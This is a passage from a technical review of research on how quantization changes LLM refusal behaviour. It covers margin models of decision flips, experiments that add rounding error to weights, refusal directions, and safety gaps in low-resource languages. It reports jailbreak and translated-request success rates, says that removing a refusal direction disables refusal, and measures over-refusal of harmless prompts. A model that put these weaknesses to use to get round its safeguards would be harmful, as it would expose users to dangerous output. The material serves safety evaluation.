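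Shewale and colleagues also tested three chat models as judges, asking each to pick the better of two replies by answering "A" or "B". This task is closer to how a chat model chooses the first word of a refusal, and here the formula sometimes predicted too few flips. For Qwen2.5-3B under plain rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some decisions flipped despite margins of 3s to 5s, where the formula predicts almost no flips.

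Razan and Shivam found a similar problem with refusal itself in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (2026). According to Kaya, they compared real four-bit rounding errors with random noise in the weights and measured the effect on the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted fewer flips than real rounding caused. But the refusals that flipped were the ones the original model had favoured by the smallest margins, as the margin account would suggest.

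Bias tests show the same ordering. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The margin is therefore a good guide to which decisions are at risk of changing, but the formula's probabilities are too rough to certify that a build is safe.

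As on bias tests, flips in opposite directions can leave the overall score almost unchanged. One of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, built on Llama-3.2-1B, changed 119 decisions under NF4, but its accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar balance in language models answering benchmark questions. Wrong answers were more likely to change than right ones, but there were fewer of them, so the two kinds of flip were roughly equal in number.

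### Shrinking margins

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). According to Kaya's summary, they found that quantization shrinks margins and affects some kinds of decision more than others. They dispute the idea that rounding acts as random noise.

Shrinkage alone wouldn't flip a decision if the model always picked the higher score, because half of a positive margin is still positive. But it would make the decision easier for noise to flip. Cutting a margin from 4s to 2s raises the chance of a flip from 0.003% to 2.3%, the same as removing a bit. Shrinkage would also matter when software samples tokens at random according to their scores. At the standard setting, the model picks the lower-scoring of two candidate tokens 1.8% of the time when their scores differ by 4, and 11.9% of the time when they differ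 by 2.

The evidence that rounding shrinks margins is mixed. Shewale and colleagues saw margins shrink under plain four-bit rounding, by roughly 40% in their smallest reward model. But a formula that allowed for shrinkage predicted new flips better in only 17 of their 30 combinations.

### One rounding error, two opposite shifts

A build has one fixed set of rounding errors that affects every prompt, but the margin formula treats the noise on each prompt as a fresh random draw. If the model relies on many of the same weights to refuse different requests, those errors can shift all of its refusals in the same direction, and testing more prompts will not average out the shift.

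Kaya designed an experiment to detect this, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds used plain rounding at 4.50 bits per weight, with an eight-bit build of each model for comparison. In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply that they had to continue. In the other, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning.

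Two of the models shifted in opposite directions. With the compliant opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in that test, but its compliance on the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B showed no clear shift in either test. It had become 10 points more compliant on an earlier set of 200 jailbreaks, but the rise shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new ones and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

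The four-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model had not simply become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance.

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. He isolated the rounding error by subtracting each model's original weights from its four-bit weights, then added altered versions of that error to the 16-bit weights. In different versions, he reversed the error's sign, scaled it up or down, shuffled its values within each group of 64 weights, or replaced it with random noise of equal size.

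| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

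A positive number means more compliance. The first row differs slightly from the results for the actual four-bit builds because even a nearly identical copy produces some different replies.

The six shuffled and random versions of the error average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, so disturbances of this size have no consistent direction. The real error has a consistent direction, and its effect grows as the error gets larger and changes sign when the error is reversed. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific pattern of rounding error.

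The margin model can accommodate this if it allows the rounding error in a single build to shift a whole class of replies. Averaged over many possible rounding errors, the shift may well be close to zero, as Ferrara assumes, but a user runs only one build. The sum that defines the shift also implies that reversing every error should reverse the effect and halving every error should halve it, which is close to what Kaya found.

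Kaya's case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions shift by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, so part of its shift may come from the sizes of the errors in each group rather than their positions. Neither reversed version alone differs significantly from the original model, though each differs clearly from the real build. Six random draws per model are also too few to show how unusual the real error is.

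Other four-bit methods create different errors and gave different results. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies by 4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M didn't shift either model. MXFP4, a four-bit floating-point format, reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16.0 points and left Qwen2.5-3B's about the same. Yet it lowered the likelihood both models assigned to ordinary text more than any other working four-bit format did.

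Quantization can also shift over-refusal in opposite directions in different models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, four-bit quantization raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts by 22.4 percentage points and lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 15.2 points. The average across all the models in that study rose only from 18.6% to 19.1%. Random noise could produce either shift if most of that model's decisions were just to one side of the boundary between refusing and answering, but a directional push like the one Kaya measured would be a simpler explanation.

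Kaya's results also show that a quality check can easily miss a change in refusal behaviour. Half of the real error changed Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood on ordinary replies by only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for a perplexity test to detect, but it lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. This change was toward refusal, but the same test could just as easily miss a change toward compliance.

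### Why labels change even at eight bits

At eight bits, the noise should be about a sixteenth as large as at four bits, and a single decision should almost never flip. But Kaya's eight-bit builds changed up to about a tenth of the judge's labels when he supplied the compliant opening. The software did not cause these changes, since both models he checked produced identical text when he ran the same 16-bit weights twice on 100 prompts.

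Rounding probably changes some replies because the model chooses many tokens in each one. In a reply of 128 tokens, rounding can change a word if the top two candidates are nearly tied at just one point, and every later token then follows from different text. Only 7% to 35% of the eight-bit replies matched the originals token for token. Once the text has diverged, a model that was almost equally likely to refuse or comply can do either.

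This also explains why the share of changed labels only roughly doubled, to between 8.0% and 18.5%, when going from eight bits to four increased the noise about sixteenfold. Much of that share comes from prompts on which the model's replies vary between runs anyway. When Kaya sampled replies at random, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a 16-bit run disagreed with a four-bit run on 19.4%.

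Models that make one decision without writing a reply fit the simple account better. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that, in two such models, eight-bit GGUF builds changed about 1% of decisions, while restarting the same software changed none. The four-bit builds changed at least 5 percentage points more decisions than any restart or change of software.

### The refusal direction survives

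Some researchers have looked for the damage inside quantized models. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

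Quantization seems to leave the refusal direction almost unchanged. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) applied LLM.int8() and AWQ to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all four quantized models, they found the direction at the same layer and token position as in the original. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, usually moved it. When they removed the direction from the compressed Llama-2 models, attacks succeeded far more often, so refusal still depended on it.

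A model can refuse less often even when the direction survives rounding. Kadadekar compared the directions in AWQ and GPTQ builds with those in the originals, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. Every build scored above 0.97, including the one whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points, so the score could not separate dangerous builds from harmless ones.

The two findings are compatible because a direction can stay the same while a prompt's position along it changes. A harmful request might still move the activations toward refusal, but not far enough for the model to refuse. Kaya tested this by measuring the position. It moved away from refusal in four-bit Qwen2.5-3B and slightly toward it in four-bit Llama-3.2-3B, matching the changes in behaviour. Reversing the rounding errors shifted each model the opposite way.

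Position was also a poor predictor of behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 and one of the random errors moved the position nearly as far as the default build did, but neither made the model more compliant. The default build moved it even further on the jailbreak prompts, where behaviour did not change. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error produced the largest rise in refusal even though it moved the position away from refusal. Something later in the network must also affect the outcome, and none of these studies has identified it.

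The link between rounding and refusal is clearer in the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured the error that three-bit rounding caused along the refusal direction in one sensitive layer of each of two models. This error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, partly because Qwen's total error in that layer was more than four times as large. A few extreme values widened the range that the rounding had to cover, so the other values were stored less precisely.

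Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, argue that the damage depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with those extreme values. If so, the noise scale varies between behaviours, although Ferrara assumes it is uniform, and a model could lose even a strong refusal because rounding causes unusually large errors in the channels that carry it. The noise scale can also vary between inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different three- and four-bit methods tended to do the most damage on the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors.

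### Below four bits

Most of the direct evidence on margins comes from four-bit models. Shewale and colleagues tested the formula only at four bits, Razan and Shivam compared random noise only with four-bit errors, and Kaya built all of his altered errors from four-bit rounding. The work on the refusal direction in quantized weights also stops at four bits. In the central step of the worked example, the noise doubles at three bits and again at two while the margins stay the same. This is a calculation, and nobody has checked it by measuring refusal margins in the same chat model at four, three and two bits.

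Kaya's test with doubled rounding errors comes closest to such a check. The doubled errors are about as large as those from three-bit rounding, although a real three-bit build would have a different error pattern. Both shifts were about 70% larger than in the actual four-bit builds, with no sudden collapse. This is consistent with the margin model, because the original models already complied with these prompts fairly often and many of the margins were probably narrow, which produces a gradual change.

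At two bits, rounding may no longer act as noise around an intact margin. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. At four bits, a model's computations keep their original pattern but lose accuracy as errors accumulate, whereas at two bits key parts of the network can stop working. A wide margin in the original model would then offer little protection, because the computation that produced it would be gone. Ferrara's "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B keeps its attention weights at more than two bits, so it may have kept refusing because it avoided this collapse, however wide its margins were.

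## Do other languages lose more ability than English?

Most studies find that models lose more ability in other languages than in English at two or three bits, and at four bits in small models. The differences nearly vanish at eight bits, and in some four-bit builds ability fell more in English than in other languages. The larger losses outside English may occur because a model's margin between right and wrong answers is narrower in languages that were rare in its training data, so the same rounding error could reduce its ability more.

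### Automatic tests and human ratings

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study. It tested quantized versions of four models from the company Cohere, with 8 to 103 billion parameters, in up to 23 languages. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, translation and whether a model replies in the user's language. Losses are relative to the original score, so a fall from 50 to 49 counts as a 2% loss.

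On average, languages with non-Latin scripts lost more ability than Latin-script languages. In the 103B model at four bits, with one scale for each column of weights, they lost 1.9% and Latin-script languages lost 0.7%. Giving smaller groups of weights their own scales cut these losses to 0.7% and 0.4%. In the 8B model at four bits, the losses were 3.7% and 3.0%. With eight-bit weights, both groups lost almost nothing.

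On school mathematics, the biggest gap was between English and the other languages, regardless of script. The four-bit 35B model lost 2.2% in English but an average of 12.2% in German, Spanish and French. Adding Japanese and Chinese raised that average only to 13.1%. The 103B model, however, lost more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%).

Human ratings pointed to much more damage than automatic tests did. In Japanese, the four-bit 103B model lost 1.7% on automatic tests but 16.0% when native-level speakers compared its replies with the original model's on 150 demanding prompts. The two figures are on different scales. The human one appears to measure how often raters preferred the quantized model, relative to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. If so, a 16% drop means they preferred it 42% of the time. With 150 prompts, chance alone could easily move that rate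 by 8 points.

Human ratings also didn't show consistently larger losses in other languages than in English. Ratings fell by 16.6% in French, 7.4% in English, and 4.6% in both Korean and Spanish. On an easier set of prompts, raters slightly preferred the quantized model in Japanese, while English ratings fell by 10.0%. These results are reasonable evidence that automatic tests miss some damage, but not that quantization harms Japanese more than English.

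Later work on Bangla also found little loss at eight bits. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 0.2 percentage points on any of five tests, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points on general knowledge and less than 1 point on the other four. They also reported that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57% of its accuracy, but the name of the quantized file suggests that it came from a separately fine-tuned model, so quantization may not be the cause.

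### Perplexity at three bits

The losses are far more uneven at three bits. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, applied GPTQ to two 3B models, using 128 English samples as calibration data, and measured perplexity in nine languages:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was after quantization than before.

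| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose from 7.99 to 34.91 in Arabic and from 13.71 to 18.56 in English. A token covers a different amount of text in each language, so Arabic's lower starting value doesn't mean that the original model was better at Arabic. Comparing each language with its own starting value avoids most of this problem. Each figure comes from only 32 text samples, but the gaps are large and the order of the languages is similar in both models.

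The answer is less clear for accuracy, because it depends on how the loss is measured. On GlobalMMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, Qwen2.5-3B lost slightly more in English (22.9 points) than in Japanese (21.4) or Korean (21.9). But guessing alone would score 25%, and the model lost a much smaller share of its accuracy above that level in English (58%) than in Japanese (79%) or Korean (88%). Its Korean score fell to 28.1%, close to guessing.

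### Small models at four bits

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with NF4, the four-bit format with unevenly spaced values. NF4 uses no calibration data, so English calibration text can't explain any differences between languages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a harder knowledge and reasoning test with ten options per question.

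| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −4.9 | −4.3 | −5.4 | +0.2 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 | −3.6 |
| Russian | −6.7 | −5.6 | −16.1 | +1.6 |
| Japanese | −5.0 | −5.8 | −7.5 | −3.9 |
| Arabic | −0.7 | −11.4 | −7.5 | −2.7 |
| Swahili | −5.5 | −7.1 | −9.9 | −7.0 |

Soualhi concludes that quantization does not affect all non-Latin scripts equally and that the pattern depends on the model family. The results support the first conclusion better than the second, because differences within a family are as large as those between families. Arabic scores fell 11.4 points in one Gemma model and 0.7 in the other, while Russian scores fell sharply in one Qwen model but rose slightly in another.

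Some scores also reflect a failure to answer in the required form. Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% in Hindi before quantization, below the 10% expected from guessing. In Soualhi's logs, models with scores this low often produced something other than a valid answer. The table leaves out Hindi and Yoruba for this reason, and the Swahili result for Qwen 3.5 2B, which scored 11.1% before quantization, deserves little weight.

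Accuracy scores can also miss a decline in a model's ability to stay in the user's language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested two 7B reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, on mathematics in eight languages. Three four-bit quantization methods lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Changes in the share of working written in the requested language ranged from −6.8 to +4.3 points, and the method that lowered accuracy least was the worst at keeping the working in that language.

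A model can even gain accuracy by switching languages. At full precision, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B almost stopped reasoning in Bengali when it moved from easy to medium Bengali problems, and its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect the switch in language.

### English calibration data

The best-tested explanation is that developers calibrate their builds on English. GPTQ runs the calibration text through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. It then computes

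H = 2XXᵀ + λI

where λI is a small constant added for stability. H records which combinations of inputs are common in the calibration text. GPTQ uses it to adjust the weights so that rounding errors largely cancel for those combinations, at the expense of rarer ones. If Arabic text often produces combinations that are rare in English, the errors will not cancel there.

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, tested this directly. They made four-bit builds that differed only in the language of the calibration text, keeping its total length fixed, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia in ten languages. Dividing the results for Llama-3.1-8B by the original's perplexity gives these ratios:

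| Language | Plain 4-bit, no calibration | GPTQ, English | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Chinese | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Swahili | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Sotho | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| Hausa | 1.42 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

After calibration on English text, every language except English did worse than it had under plain rounding. Calibrating on all ten languages removed most of the gap without hurting English. This result is close to a best case because the calibration text covered every language in the test. Hausa and Sotho still lost more than English, as they did under plain rounding, so calibration is not the only cause.

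In Qwen2.5-7B, the language of the calibration data may be the main reason other languages lose more ability than English. Seven of the nine other languages lost more than English when the model was calibrated on English text. With calibration on a mix of ten languages, perplexity rose by 9% in English and by 2 to 6% in the others.

Calibrating on the target language does not always help. Llama did worse in all ten languages, including Swahili, when calibrated on Swahili alone than when calibrated on English. Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to a narrow range of intermediate values in the Swahili sample, which left GPTQ poorly calibrated for larger values in the test text. The gains in accuracy were also much smaller than those in perplexity. On GlobalMMLU, switching from English to the ten-language mix raised Llama's average from 48.9% to 50.2%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points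 on each figure.

Other methods depend less on the calibration language. Under AWQ, changing the calibration language changed Llama's average perplexity by only about 3%. But the AWQ results can't be used to measure how much ability was lost in each language, because several are implausibly good. Zulu perplexity, for example, fell from 13.41 in the original model to 10.20 in the English-calibrated build, which suggests that the two figures aren't comparable.

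For GGUF files, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) compares an importance matrix made from English text with one made from Bengali text. It uses COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.6 before quantization when translating from English into Bengali. At four bits it scored 75.1 with either matrix. At two bits it scored 44.9 with the English matrix and 48.0 with the Bengali one, so the Bengali matrix recovered only about a tenth of the loss. For translation into English at two bits, the paper's text reports a gain from using the Bengali matrix, but its table shows a loss.

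Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, made similar builds of Llama 3.3 70B, using importance matrices computed from English, Norwegian and Malayalam text. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, even at a nominal two bits. The title's claim is broader than these results support. They tested the builds only in English and Norwegian, which are closely related, and a 70B model can absorb more error than the 3B models in which Thomas found the widest gaps.

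English calibration is therefore a well-supported cause of uneven loss under GPTQ, particularly in smaller models. The evidence is much weaker for AWQ and GGUF, and calibration can't explain the differences under NF4.

### Words split into more tokens

Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, learn mostly from well-represented languages, so they tend to keep English words whole and break words in other languages into pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a finding by Petrov and colleagues that token counts vary 2- to 15-fold across languages. When a model needs more tokens to read or write the same sentence, rounding can introduce errors at more steps, and each token carries less meaning that could help correct them.

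This is plausible, but the evidence comes from full-precision models. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects. Accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word in all 50 comparisons, but only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowers accuracy. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 54 tokenizers and found that the choice of tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training text, but it could not separate the effect of training text from the effect of script.

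Soualhi attributes the 16-point Russian loss in Qwen 3.5 2B to word-splitting. But the 4B model presumably splits Russian words the same way, and its Russian score rose. The answers were also single tokens, so errors could not accumulate from one token to the next. A proper test would quantize models that differ only in their tokenizers, and none of these studies did that.

### Less training text and narrower margins

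A model may score the right token above the alternatives by a smaller margin in languages with fewer training examples. Suppose its typical margin is 4s in English and 2s in Bengali, where s is the noise scale at four bits. At three bits, the margin formula predicts that rounding would flip 2.3% of decisions in English and 16% in Bengali, even though the noise is the same in both languages.

Some evidence suggests that languages with less training text lose more. Marchisio and colleagues compared losses in nine languages with the amount of text each has in mC4, a public collection of web pages. That amount accounted for 24% of the variation in loss at eight bits and 63% in the harshest four-bit build. Cohere has not published the models' training mixture, so mC4 is only a stand-in. Marie and Fujita similarly found that languages with poorer translations at full precision usually lost more.

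Tests on reward models and bias showed that uncertain decisions tend to flip first. However, none of the multilingual studies measured a model's margins in several languages and checked whether they predicted the losses. The explanation fits what researchers know about rounding, but the evidence linking it to language is indirect.

### Script, training text or distance from English?

Many of the languages in these studies differ from English in several ways. In Marchisio and colleagues' sample, the three languages with the least text in mC4 were Korean, Chinese and Arabic, which all use non-Latin scripts. Marie and Fujita's translation results help to separate the effect of script from that of training text, because their sample includes Japanese, which has plenty of training text despite its non-Latin script, and Zulu, which has little but uses the Latin script. The table shows how many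 COMET points two-bit Q2_K builds lost when translating from English.

| Language | Script | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Polish | Latin | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 16.2 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Zulu | Latin | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.8 |

Script seems unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between languages, although COMET points are not strictly comparable across them. Japanese lost about as little as French, while Zulu, which uses the Latin script, lost the most in both of the larger models. Zulu's small loss in Qwen3-8B means little because the unquantized model already translated into Zulu badly. Swahili, also written in the Latin script, lost more than English in all four of Soualhi's models, and retrieval tests in 26 languages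 showed no consistent script effect.

The amount of training text fits these results better, but not completely. Chinese is one of Qwen's main training languages, yet in Thomas's three-bit Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose 2.39 times in Chinese, compared with 1.64 times in French. Japanese and Italian have almost the same amount of text in mC4, but Marchisio and colleagues' four-bit 35B model lost 2.3% in Japanese and 0.1% in Italian.

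Both exceptions involve GPTQ calibrated on English, which suggests that a language's distance from English matters partly because the calibration text is in English. A language with vocabulary and grammar like English's would share more of the input combinations that GPTQ protects. That would also explain why Japanese degraded so much in Thomas's GPTQ builds and so little in the larger GGUF translation models, although those experiments also differed in model size and in what they measured. Script could still have a smaller effect of its own, but none of these studies compared one language in two scripts, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin.

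## Do quantized models become less safe in other languages?

Three widely used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave fewer safe replies to harmful requests in Korean and Arabic when quantized to four bits, while their English replies changed much less. But most of the lost safe replies were replaced by nonsense or irrelevant text, and harmful replies became more common in some builds and less common in others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one study. In two of its three models, the safety gap between English and the other languages was already far larger at 16 bits than anything quantization added.

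### The gap at full precision

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, those with little training text, and found that GPT-4 often answered them. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) puts the success rate at 79%, against less than 15% in high-resource languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the average share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of available text fell. That paper introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, which many later studies use.

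Simply translating a harmful request now mostly fails to get a harmful reply from commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent 47 MultiJail prompts to seven models in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight replies) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Across all the models, language had no statistically significant effect on whether a reply was harmful, although it did affect whether the reply made sense. Conversations that approached a harmful request over several turns still drew harmful replies, including in English. Harmful response rates ranged from 42% to 71% in Swahili and from 53% to 84% in English, depending on the model.

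The gap between English and other languages is even smaller in newer commercial models. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across a set of four languages that includes English. The older open model Llama 3 8B scored 0.61 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, so it averaged about 0.50 in the other three.

People who run quantized copies usually choose small open models, and these still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Korean and Arabic, and 43.9% in low-resource languages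 such as Swahili and Amharic. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%.

The safety gap between English and other languages can be wide even for languages with plenty of text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, given 313 harmful prompts, produced 6 unsafe replies in English, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. In Kadadekar's tests, the four-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds of this same model had the largest drop in refusals. An English test would detect that drop, but not the much lower level of safety that Japanese users had before quantization.

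### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Aziz and colleagues used the models' activations to tell these two causes apart. They computed a "harmfulness direction" from requests in ten high-resource languages, using the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction. A request's position along this direction is its harmfulness score.

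The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and many fell below the range where the models usually refuse.

Aziz and colleagues then tried to fix the problem without retraining the models. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language to adjust a small classifier, and added the harmfulness direction to the activations whenever the classifier flagged a request. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Much of the necessary information was therefore already in the models. In Qwen, though, two-thirds of the remaining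 failures were requests that the classifier flagged but the model still answered, so a low score can't explain every failure.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in another language:

retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

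Here each r is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests in that language. A value of 100% would mean that harmful requests move the activations as far along the English direction as they do in English. Nearly every combination of model and language was below 10%, with the exception of Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Several values were negative, including −7% for Amharic in Llama.

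The two results are partly compatible, because a small shift can separate harmful from harmless requests if scores within each group vary little. The methods also differ, since Oppong and colleagues used a direction from English alone and reported one fixed layer, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the best layer for each model. The negative values are harder to reconcile, because they mean that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their models split Amharic into so many fragments that this may distort the measurement. They also found at least one clear case in which a Mistral model evidently understood a harmful request but answered it in fluent Swahili instead of refusing.

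The lower harmfulness scores suggest that when a model does refuse a request in a low-resource language, it does so by only a narrow margin. The same rounding error from quantization should then turn a larger share of these refusals into compliance than in English. The drop in percentage points could still be small, because the refusal rate starts lower. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.8% of harmful requests in Amharic at full precision, so its refusal rate there can't fall by more than 9.8 points.

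### Harmless because unintelligible

Refusal rates in low-resource languages can also be misleadingly high. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, and the model refused all of them by the standard measure. But the judge rated 96.2% of those refusals low quality, and the model failed to help with 74.4% of harmless requests. It often didn't engage with the Hausa text at all.

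*AfriGuard* (Azime, 2026) found the same problem across ten African languages, where models often gave no harmful help only because their replies were too poor to help with anything. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), weak comprehension of Yoruba also lowered the apparent success of attacks. *The Language Barrier* (2024) had already found that GPT-4's replies to harmful requests became both more harmful and less relevant in lower-resource languages. The first effect raises the measured attack success rate, and the second lowers it.

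Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones can reveal when a model's refusal rate is a misleading measure of safety. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm. Quantization could make refusal rates misleading in the same way by making a model less coherent.

### Safe replies in English, Korean and Arabic

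Al Hakim and colleagues measured refusal in English, Korean and Arabic before and after quantization. They sent MultiJail's 315 prompts in each language to Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without added jailbreak wording. Each model answered every prompt three times with different random seeds, at 16 bits and under five quantization methods. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant).

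The table shows the original share of safe replies and the change in percentage points under each method. It leaves out Gemma under SmoothQuant, which produced almost nothing but nonsense.

| Model and language | Safe at 16 bits (%) | FP8 | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | AWQ (4 bits) | GPTQ (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 92.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 | – | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9 | −2.4 | −1.1 | – | −5.6 | −7.0 |
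| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1 | +0.5 | +1.7 | – | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama, English | 83.3 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −5.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 | −1.5 | −3.6 | −5.4 | −7.2 | −16.5 |
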